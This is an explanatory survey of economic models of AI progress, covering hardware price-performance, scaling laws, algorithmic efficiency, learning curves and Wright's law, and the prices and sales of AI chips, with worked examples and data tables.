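# Economic models of cost and performance improvement in AI hardware and algorithms

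## What gets cheaper, what gets better and how output enters

Economic models of cost and performance improvement describe how a technology becomes cheaper or better, how much effort each gain takes, and how much the gain adds to what people produce. Economists first developed these models for older industries, such as farming and semiconductors, and have begun to apply them to artificial intelligence. In AI, the chips that do the arithmetic and the algorithms that use it to produce a working model improve at different rates. Spending has also grown quickly, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model is strong because of a larger budget or a better idea, so much of the economics consists of separating these two causes.

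A developer spends money on chips to get arithmetic operations, which it uses to produce a model with a certain capability. Better algorithms make each operation contribute more to that capability. People then use the model for tasks that add to output, meaning a firm's revenue or a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Each step has its own units, and a large gain at one step may produce only a small gain at the next.

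### What a dollar of hardware buys

Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates it by adding up the computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what the buyers paid. Speed alone is a misleading measure because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as its P100 did at launch in 2016, but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. These performance figures are peak speeds from specification sheets. Real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on the software, the memory and the links between chips.

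Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, while inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for the number of operations each requires. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the software must also work backwards through the model to find how to correct each parameter, which takes twice as many operations as running it.

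OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI lists it at 3.1 × 10²³. Processing one more token at inference takes only 350 billion operations, but by the same rule, total inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 900 billion for GPT-3.

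### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and its training compute. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows, so a developer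 must divide a fixed compute budget between the two. For ten times the compute, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating these curves as local empirical models, since different experimental conditions produce different slopes.

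The revised advice was itself an improvement in algorithms. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, and its smaller size cut the cost of each token at inference to about a quarter of Gopher's.

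Economists measure such gains by holding the result fixed and calculating how much compute it takes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. In its simplest example, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. GPT-2's loss is now easy to match, and the compute needed to reproduce an old result may fall at a different rate from the compute needed for results at the frontier.

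Most estimates of "algorithmic" progress also include better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* credits with a large part of the measured gains. The definition leaves out inference, however. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more text than this so that they are cheap to run. Such a model is inefficient by the training measure but may be the cheapest choice overall for a company with many users.

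### Effective compute and how to read growth rates

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. On a graph of capability against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, a better algorithm shifts the whole line to the left. If the shift is a factor of three, a developer using the same compute reaches a capability that would have taken three times as much with the old algorithm. This calculation assumes that the two lines are parallel, so that the factor is the same for small and large models, but some retraining experiments contradict this.

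Suppose that in one year hardware gives 1.4 times more computing per dollar, algorithms become 3 times as efficient, and the developer spends 3 times as much. Spending and hardware together give 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times the training compute, and better algorithms raise effective compute to 3 × 4.2 = 12.6 times its earlier level. These numbers are illustrative, but the hardware and spending figures are close to measured ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year and the cost of training by a factor of 3.5, which implies that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 5 / 3.5 = 1.4.

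Researchers quote growth as an annual factor, a doubling time or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, and the same trend can sound quite different in each. An annual factor of g corresponds to a doubling time of 12 × log 2 / log g months, so growth by a factor of 3 a year means doubling every 7.6 months. The base-10 logarithm of g gives the orders of magnitude per year. The table applies these conversions to the trends from Epoch AI and to the example.

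| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute in the example | 12.6 | 3.3 months | 1.10 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Algorithmic efficiency in the example | 3 | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 |
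| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Logarithms also allow a fair division of credit among factors that multiply, because their logarithms add. In the example, algorithms and spending each account for about 43 percent of the growth in effective compute, and hardware accounts for the remaining 13 percent or so.

### Bought, discovered and learned

Epoch AI has applied the same method to training compute alone. For leading models since 2018, chips became 1.41 times faster each year, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times longer. On a log scale, more chips account for about 41 percent of the growth and longer runs for 33 percent. Developers must pay for additional chips, and longer runs use chip time that could have gone to other work, so close to three quarters of the growth in training compute came from greater spending. The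 rest came from faster chips, which also cost money.

Better algorithms and better chip designs come from research. Chipmakers also learn by producing, so a factory that has made a product for years tends to make it more cheaply. Price-performance reflects both research and production experience, but it also depends on the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's margin is high. If Nvidia cut prices only by accepting a lower margin, price-performance would improve even though neither its chips nor the way they are made had improved.

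The distinction matters most for the future, because a budget that triples every year is 243 times its original size after five years, and somebody has to supply the money. If spending in the example stopped growing, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 a year instead of 12.6. A discovery also costs money, in salaries and experiments, but once researchers have made it, every later training run can use it, and often other companies can too.

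### From capability to tasks and output

Loss is a poor guide to how useful a model is, and ordinary tests soon stop being informative because models score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to remain useful for longer by combining 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between capability and difficulty, reaching 50 percent where the two are equal. Enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks for a computer to fit all these numbers at once, so two models can be compared even if they have no test in common.

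The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and likens the index to an IQ test, in which scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Trends can also be compared. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A single score doesn't show how a model's performance varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their overall scores on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which inflates its score.

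Economists usually connect the steps with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. The exponent in a scaling law is an elasticity, and the elasticity of loss with respect to compute is about −0.05. ECI points already behave like logarithms, so Cunningham and colleagues apply the elasticity to the exponential of the score and use a value of about 6.5, which means each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. If algorithmic gains count the same as extra compute, the 12.6-fold increase in the example would add 16 or 17 points.

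The economic value of those points is much harder to establish. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The ability to complete longer tasks can help raise output but doesn't guarantee it. If software drafts a report in seconds and a person still needs an hour to check it, the number of finished reports depends mostly on the checking. Cunningham and colleagues add that capability may grow narrowly, with models becoming very good at improving algorithms but much less good at the rest of the economy's work. The index could then rise with little change in GDP.

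Elasticities multiply along a chain, so gains shrink at each step where the elasticity is below 1. In an invented example, 1 percent more effective compute leads to 0.5 percent more tasks done, and 1 percent more tasks leads to 0.1 percent more output. The elasticity of output with respect to effective compute is then 0.05, and if it stays constant, 12.6 times the effective compute raises output by about 13 percent. Real elasticities are difficult to observe, but they can sometimes be inferred from spending. A firm that minimises its costs shifts money between inputs until an extra dollar adds the same output whichever input it buys. Under constant returns to scale, where doubling every input doubles output, each input's elasticity then equals its share of the firm's spending, which can be calculated from the firm's accounts.

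### Three families of model

Learning curves relate unit cost to experience or time. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Under Moore's law, read as a cost model, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. Learning curves suit chips better than algorithms because factories make chips by the million, while a developer can copy an algorithm at almost no cost.

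Research production functions relate research effort, measured in people and compute for experiments, to the rate at which a technology improves. Their central parameter is the return to research, r, which is the long-run percentage gain in the technology from one percent more effort.

Growth accounting divides output growth among inputs, weighting each input's growth by its share of costs, and assigns the remainder to productivity. Economists use it to estimate what cheaper computing and more capable software have added to GDP.

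Together, the three families address how fast AI gets cheaper and better, how much effort and hardware each gain takes, and how much output the gains add.

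## Learning curves and how well they have predicted costs

Learning curves date from 1936, when Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published a paper on aeroplane costs. Wright found that the cost of building a given model in a given factory fell in a regular way as more planes were finished. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright's explanation was that workers became familiar with the process and materials and had better tools. Wright considered only better ways of making a fixed design, not improvements from new designs. That restriction matters for AI because developers and chipmakers bring out new designs all the time.

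### Two formulas for falling costs

Under Wright's law, the cost of one unit is

c = c₀(x / x₀)^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, and c₀ is the unit cost when cumulative production was x₀. The elasticity of cost with respect to cumulative production is −w. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give w = 0.32 as a typical value, or a learning rate of 20 percent. The 200th unit then costs 80 percent as much as the 100th. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times the production, reduce the cost to 11 percent of its starting level. Forecasters still use the formula. For example, *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

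Moore's law, as a cost model, has time in place of production:

c = c₀e^(−mt)

Gordon Moore's original observation concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but economists apply Moore's law to any technology. Its formula includes nothing that a firm or government does, which is why the economist Kenneth Arrow disliked such models. *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics* quotes his 1962 complaint that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and give policymakers nothing to adjust.

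In most data, the two formulas make the same predictions. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀e^(gt), Wright's law becomes c = c₀e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with an annual rate of cost decline m = wg. For example, if w is 0.32 and cumulative production grows at 25 percent a year, cost falls at 8 percent a year (both rates compounded continuously). The logarithm of cost then follows a straight line whether it is plotted against time or against the logarithm of cumulative production. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979.

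In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) checked the identity on 51 products and technologies by estimating w directly and comparing it with m / g, the ratio of the two trends. The table gives five of their cases. Rates are annual changes in the natural logarithm, so 0.121 is a fall of about 11 percent and 0.498 is a fall of about 39 percent.

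| Technology | Cost decline, m | Growth of cumulative production, g | m / g | Fitted w | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 44% |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.380 | 23% |
| Beer | 0.036 | 0.146 | 0.247 | 0.235 | 15% |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.092 | 0.239 | 0.206 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.106 | 0.071 | 5% |

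The match is close except where production was erratic, as with wind turbines. Ups and downs in annual production usually do little to separate the two laws, because adding up production over many years smooths them out. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of growth in cumulative production is roughly tanh(g/2) times the variance of growth in annual production, where g is the growth rate of production. At 10 percent growth a year, this factor is about 0.05, so growth in cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as growth in annual production.

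Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. Suppose annual production has doubled every year and the learning rate is 20 percent, so that cost has fallen by 20 percent a year. If production then levels off, the next doubling of cumulative production takes two years and the one after that takes four. Under Wright's law the decline in cost slows at once, while under Moore's law cost keeps falling by 20 percent a year. This difference matters a great deal for forecasts about AI, because AI's growth depends on rapidly rising spending.

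### Tests on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for predicting costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They tested Wright's law, Moore's law, a formula based on economies of scale, in which cost depends on annual production, and several variants and combinations.

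Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For all the formulas, errors grew with the forecasting horizon, and the square root of the error (measured in logarithms) rose by about 2.5 percent a year. The formula based on annual production did slightly worse over short horizons, which suggests that experience matters in addition to scale. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Information technology improved faster than the other technologies but followed the same kind of curve.

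The forecast errors are large enough to matter in practice. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Lafond and colleagues worked out how large such errors ought to be. They modelled the change in log cost each year as w times the change in log cumulative production, plus a random shock that permanently moves the cost. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m past yearly changes (m here is a count, not the rate in Moore's law), the variance of the error under Moore's law is

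σ²(τ + τ² / m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks piling up, and the second from having estimated the trend on limited data. Wright's law has the same formula when production grows steadily. For solar modules σ is 0.145, and with 40 past changes a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.51 in logarithms. The actual price should then be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two times in three. Shocks in successive years are somewhat correlated, and allowing for this widens the factor to about 1.8.

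When Lafond and colleagues made forecasts up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data, the actual errors were about as large as their theory predicted. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and the two tended to be wrong in the same direction by similar amounts. The comparison also favored Wright's law, because its forecasts used the true figures for later production. A real forecaster would have to estimate those figures and would lose some or all of the small advantage.

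Both datasets use data that earlier researchers had collected, often to study learning curves, and Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies with significant improvement and growing production. A sample selected this way can miss histories like that of coal power. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) traced American costs from 1882 to 2006. Plants' efficiency at turning heat into electricity rose from under 3 percent to more than 30 percent by about 1960, then stayed level for half a century. The cost of building plants fell until 1970 and then rose for twenty years, partly because of pollution controls, so a forecast that extended the curve in 1970 would have had the direction wrong for that whole period. The price of coal fluctuated without any long-term trend, which set a minimum cost of electricity that experience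 in running power plants could not lower.

### Nordhaus's objection

A curve that forecasts well may still mislead about cause and effect. If cost falls for reasons unrelated to production, the lower price will attract more buyers, production will rise, and the data will look the same as if production had lowered the cost. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned of this confusion between cause and effect in policy models of energy and climate change.

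Nordhaus's model has two equations. Cost falls with cumulative production, with a true exponent w, and also falls at a rate a each year regardless of production. Demand grows at a rate d each year and rises by ε percent for each 1 percent fall in price. When everything grows steadily, someone who fits an ordinary learning curve to the result obtains the exponent

(a + wd) / (d + εa)

The fitted exponent equals w only in special cases, such as when a is zero. If a = 5 percent, d = 10 percent, ε = 1 and production experience has no effect (w = 0), cost falls by 5 percent a year and production grows by 15 percent. The fitted exponent is then 0.33 and the apparent learning rate is 21 percent, almost exactly the textbook value, even though nothing is learned from production. A government subsidy for production would not lower the cost in this case.

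Fitted exponents can be implausibly large, as the one for milk shows. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, milk production improved by about 2 percent a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7 percent. The fitted exponent is 2.6, which would mean that doubling cumulative production cuts the cost by 83 percent. A more natural reading is that farming improved over time for many reasons and production happened to grow slowly.

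A regression that includes both time and cumulative production cannot reliably separate their effects on cost when production grows exponentially, because the logarithm of cumulative production then rises almost linearly with time. Small changes in the data or the method therefore produce very different estimates. In Nordhaus's examples, adding a time trend changed some fitted exponents by more than a factor of ten.

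### Evidence from wartime production

To separate the two influences, researchers need a period when production neither grew steadily nor depended on price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces based their orders on battlefield needs. The government's 1940 criteria for awarding contracts included price, but in March 1942 it replaced them with three others, the first of which was speed of delivery. Production rose sharply, levelled off and then fell, often while costs continued to decline. For example, Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per vehicle kept falling, roughly in line with Wright's law.

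Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The most detailed contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third contains contract price indices for the branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated the effect of cumulative production with and without a time trend. The learning rates in the table are calculated from their exponents.

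| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer partly concede Nordhaus's point. They find that experience did lower costs, and in the labour data, unlike in Nordhaus's examples, adding a time trend hardly changes the estimated effect of experience. But in the two datasets that measure cost or price, an ordinary learning curve overstates the effect of experience by more than half, and the time trend accounts for somewhat more than half of the decline. Across all three datasets, they attribute the declines about equally to experience and time, a conclusion they repeat in the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022).

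The labour results are the firmest. The effect of experience on contract prices is no longer statistically significant once the time trend is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own trend. The results also depend on guesses about how much firms had produced before the war, although the trend's share stays below about 70 percent under plausible guesses. Labour hours can also fall because a firm buys more machinery. An earlier study of wartime cargo ships, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite, found that new equipment explained much of what economists had attributed to learning.

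For AI, a more serious limitation is that wartime factories mostly produced fixed designs, as did the factories Wright studied. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had no monthly figures for research spending, so the effect they attribute to experience includes the effect of any research that grew along with production.

### A mechanism based on design complexity

Even if experience lowers costs, that doesn't explain why costs should follow a power law, or why they should fall faster with experience for some technologies than for others. McNerney and colleagues propose an explanation based on trial and error. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also affects the components that depend on it, so each change alters the costs of d components. Each attempt at improvement picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and its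 dependents. The new costs replace the old ones only if their total is lower.

With a single component and costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a new draw has probability c of beating the current cost c, and a successful draw halves the cost on average. The expected improvement per attempt is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2. The success rate falls from one attempt in ten at a cost of 0.1 to one in a hundred at 0.01. Because successes become rarer as cost falls but still halve it on average, cost follows a power law, falling in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

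When d components change together, they must all come out cheap at once, or nearly so, and the chance of success shrinks much faster as costs fall. The exponent becomes

w = 1 / (γd)

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γd is 1, cost halves with each doubling of attempts. If γd is 3, the learning rate is 21 percent, close to the typical value. The total number of components has no effect on the long-run rate, so a large machine made of nearly independent parts can improve faster than a small one in which everything affects everything else.

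In real designs, a few highly connected components can become bottlenecks. As the other parts get cheaper, the bottleneck makes up more and more of the total cost, which stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. If many components are equally hard to improve, their separate cost drops average out and the curve is smooth.

The model explains the shape of learning curves better than it predicts their slopes. Many combinations of γ and d give the same exponent, and the measured d depends on whether an engineer counts whole systems or individual parts. The model also does not represent production directly. Costs depend on the number of attempts at improvement, so Wright's law follows only if attempts increase in proportion to units made. This may well happen in a factory, but in a research laboratory the attempts are experiments, and their number depends on the research budget.

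### What would count as production in AI

Chips are the closest match to Wright's aeroplanes, and economists have estimated learning rates in chip making for decades. They can measure production by the number of chips or by total computing power, which has grown faster because each chip has become more powerful. For AI services, they could count tokens served or models trained. But a developer trains only a few leading models, each with a new design, so training involves little of the repetition that learning curves describe.

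The learning rate depends on which measure of experience is used, as a rough calculation with Epoch AI's growth rates from the previous section shows. Price-performance growth of 1.49 times a year makes m about 0.40. Dividing this by the logarithm of 2.5, the yearly growth factor for the computing power of chips sold, gives w = 0.44 and a learning rate of 26 percent. Using the factor of 5 for frontier training compute instead gives 16 percent. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's inference capacity more than triples each year, which would give at most 22 percent. Each learning rate comes from dividing the same price trend by a different growth rate, which is all that Sahal's identity allows when every series is exponential, so none of them measures learning.

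Tokens also fail a condition Nagy and colleagues applied to their data, that the unit should keep the same function over time. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found models on sale at input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. Tokens whose prices differ by a factor of 15,000 are different products, so a count that adds them together is a poor measure of experience.

Even with a better unit, it would be hard to tell learning through production from learning through research. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) describes a two-factor learning curve for this purpose. In its simplest form, it multiplies Wright's law by a similar term for research:

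c = c₀(x / x₀)^(−w)(R / R₀)^(−v)

Here R is accumulated research spending and v is the percentage fall in cost from 1 percent more of it. Most analysts use only one factor, production, because they lack the data to estimate two. Leaving out research spending makes production look more important than it is whenever the two rise together. A study of chemical products, cited by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, found the tightest link between production and cost where companies had run research projects on the manufacturing process. The companies had funded this research because they expected large sales.

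Much of the progress in AI services seems to come from research rather than from production experience. Du's example is DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This cuts the computation per token by a factor of 18, and the reduction applies from the first token served. Arrow concluded that people learn from solving new problems and gain little from repetition, and serving the same model to more customers is mostly repetition. Production may still help indirectly, because a company that serves trillions of tokens discovers which parts of its system are slow and has more reason to fix them.

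No experience curve for AI services is well established. Du's analysis of token prices from 2020 to 2026 relates price to time, which makes it a test of Moore's law. The fits are weak, with time explaining 19 percent of the variation in log price for the cheapest group of models and 3 percent for the most expensive. An equivalent test of Wright's law would need a long record of tokens served, but only rough proxies exist, such as the totals Google reports for its own platforms.

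On a panel whose transcript the Milken Institute (2026) published, the fund manager Catherine Wood said that AI costs fall by 54 percent per cumulative doubling, for hardware and software combined. This would be faster than the 44 percent for transistors in the data of Lafond and colleagues. Wood described the quantity that doubles only as a metric of data per unit of computing power, which is not a count of units produced or any other standard measure. Another speaker objected that capital spending on AI was soaring, but total spending can rise while the cost of each unit falls. Wood's figure is still not evidence of a learning curve, because its scale is undefined and it comes from an investor with an interest in AI's growth.

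A convincing estimate would need data like the wartime data, from a period when AI use was not closely correlated with time, along with separate records of research spending. So far, AI use and research have grown together over time. A learning rate fitted to today's AI prices can extend the current trend, but a company can't use it to predict how much cheaper its service would become if it served twice as many tokens and did no further research.

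## Prices and quantities of AI chips

Economists can test learning curves on chip production records that go back to the 1970s. The history of chip prices also shows that a price index can be very misleading, a problem that has returned with AI chips.

### Learning and prices in earlier chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly firm-level data from 1974 to 1992 on seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. They found an average learning rate of 20 percent. A firm learned about a third as much from each additional chip a rival made as from each additional chip of its own, whether or not the rival was in the same country. The rivals of a firm with a quarter of the market together make three times as many chips as it does, so on this estimate the firm learns about as much from them as from its own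 production.

Much of the learning in chip making concerns yield, the share of chips that work. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields rose because engineers deliberately worked to raise them, not simply as a by-product of production volume. Some of what the engineers learned applied only to the plant where they developed the process, so firms lost it when they moved production elsewhere.

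Few firms publish their costs, so economists often use prices. In *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) investigated why the official US producer price index showed processor prices barely falling while processors kept getting faster. The index is a matched-model index, which tracks each product's price over time. Suppose a maker sells a processor for $300, then releases one that is 50 percent faster at the same price. If the maker cuts the old processor's price to $200, both offer the same speed per dollar and the index records a fall of a third. If the old processor stays at $300 and buyers switch to the new one, the index records no change, even though buyers get 50 percent more speed per dollar.

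Intel, the dominant producer, moved towards the second practice during the 2000s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel therefore built a hedonic index, which holds quality constant by statistically estimating how price depends on it. In the 2015 working-paper version of their study, this index fell by 43 percent a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official index fell by 8 percent. Over five years, a 43 percent annual decline reduces the price of a given amount of performance to 6 percent of its starting level, while an 8 percent decline reduces it to 66 percent.

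Even a perfect price index measures only what buyers pay. In *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2005) noted that because Intel was dominant, earlier price falls may have partly reflected changes in its profit margins. She used industry estimates of Intel's operations to break the price index into components.

### Operations per dollar

AI chip prices also look sticky. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, sold for $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7 percent a year. Over the same period, performance per dollar across all AI chips grew by 49 percent a year, so the price of a given amount of performance fell by 33 percent a year. Most of that fall came from buyers switching to newer chips. Quarterly spending on the H100 and the similar H200 dropped from $23 billion in late 2024 to $0.6 billion at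 the end of 2025, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips offered 1.8 to 2.3 times the performance per dollar. Some of the apparent stickiness comes from the data, since Epoch AI uses a single price for each of the other chips and so misses any later discounts.

The estimate of 49 percent annual growth in price-performance has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent, and it averages over uneven progress. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips replaced earlier ones. The data cover only twelve quarters and one major change of chip generation, which is too little to establish a steady yearly rate.

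Comparisons between sellers are even less reliable. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. But Google designs its own chips, so the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. An outside buyer would probably have paid more than Google did for the TPU.

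Number formats also affect the result, because a chip does more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's price-performance series multiplies speed by the number of bits, so the H100 gets the same score in both formats. The series therefore leaves out the gain to a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits without harming the model and gets twice as many operations per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, 8-bit formats are now common in both inference and training at the major AI companies. The gain from shorter numbers must eventually run out, because each halving leaves fewer bits to remove.

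### Memory and links between chips

Operations per dollar is a poor guide when a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, and it can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. But a language model needs only about two operations per parameter for each token, and an 8-bit parameter takes up one byte. A chip generating a reply for a single user therefore spends most of its time waiting for parameters. It would have to generate nearly 300 replies at once before its speed was limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

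Each of those replies also uses memory, because the chip stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. This is a particular problem for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says that operators of agents must pass these results between chips and move some of them to slower storage when the chips' memory is full. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters too.

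Performance per dollar can therefore rise much faster than the specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two generations of Nvidia racks running one DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. By its specifications, the newer rack offers at most 1.5 times the performance for 1.2 times the cost, or 1.25 times the performance per dollar. The largest measured gain, in the most favorable setting, was 2.31 times, because the extra memory allowed a more efficient way of splitting the model across the chips.

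Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index attempts to measure gains in inference performance across the whole market. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. On a logarithmic scale, additional computing power accounts for 63 percent of the growth and better-balanced chips for the rest. The gap between the two growth rates is probably smaller for work that needs less memory, such as short replies.

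### How much of the growth buyers paid for

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

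The table uses annual totals of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates to separate the effects of higher spending and better price-performance. Spending was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars. The last column gives the share of growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from higher spending.

| Period | Spending | Price-performance | Computing power sold | Share of growth from spending |
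|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | × 3.1 | × 1.2 | × 3.8 | 85% |
| 2024 to 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.9 | × 3.1 | 43% |
| Both years together | × 5.0 | × 2.4 | × 11.9 | 65% |

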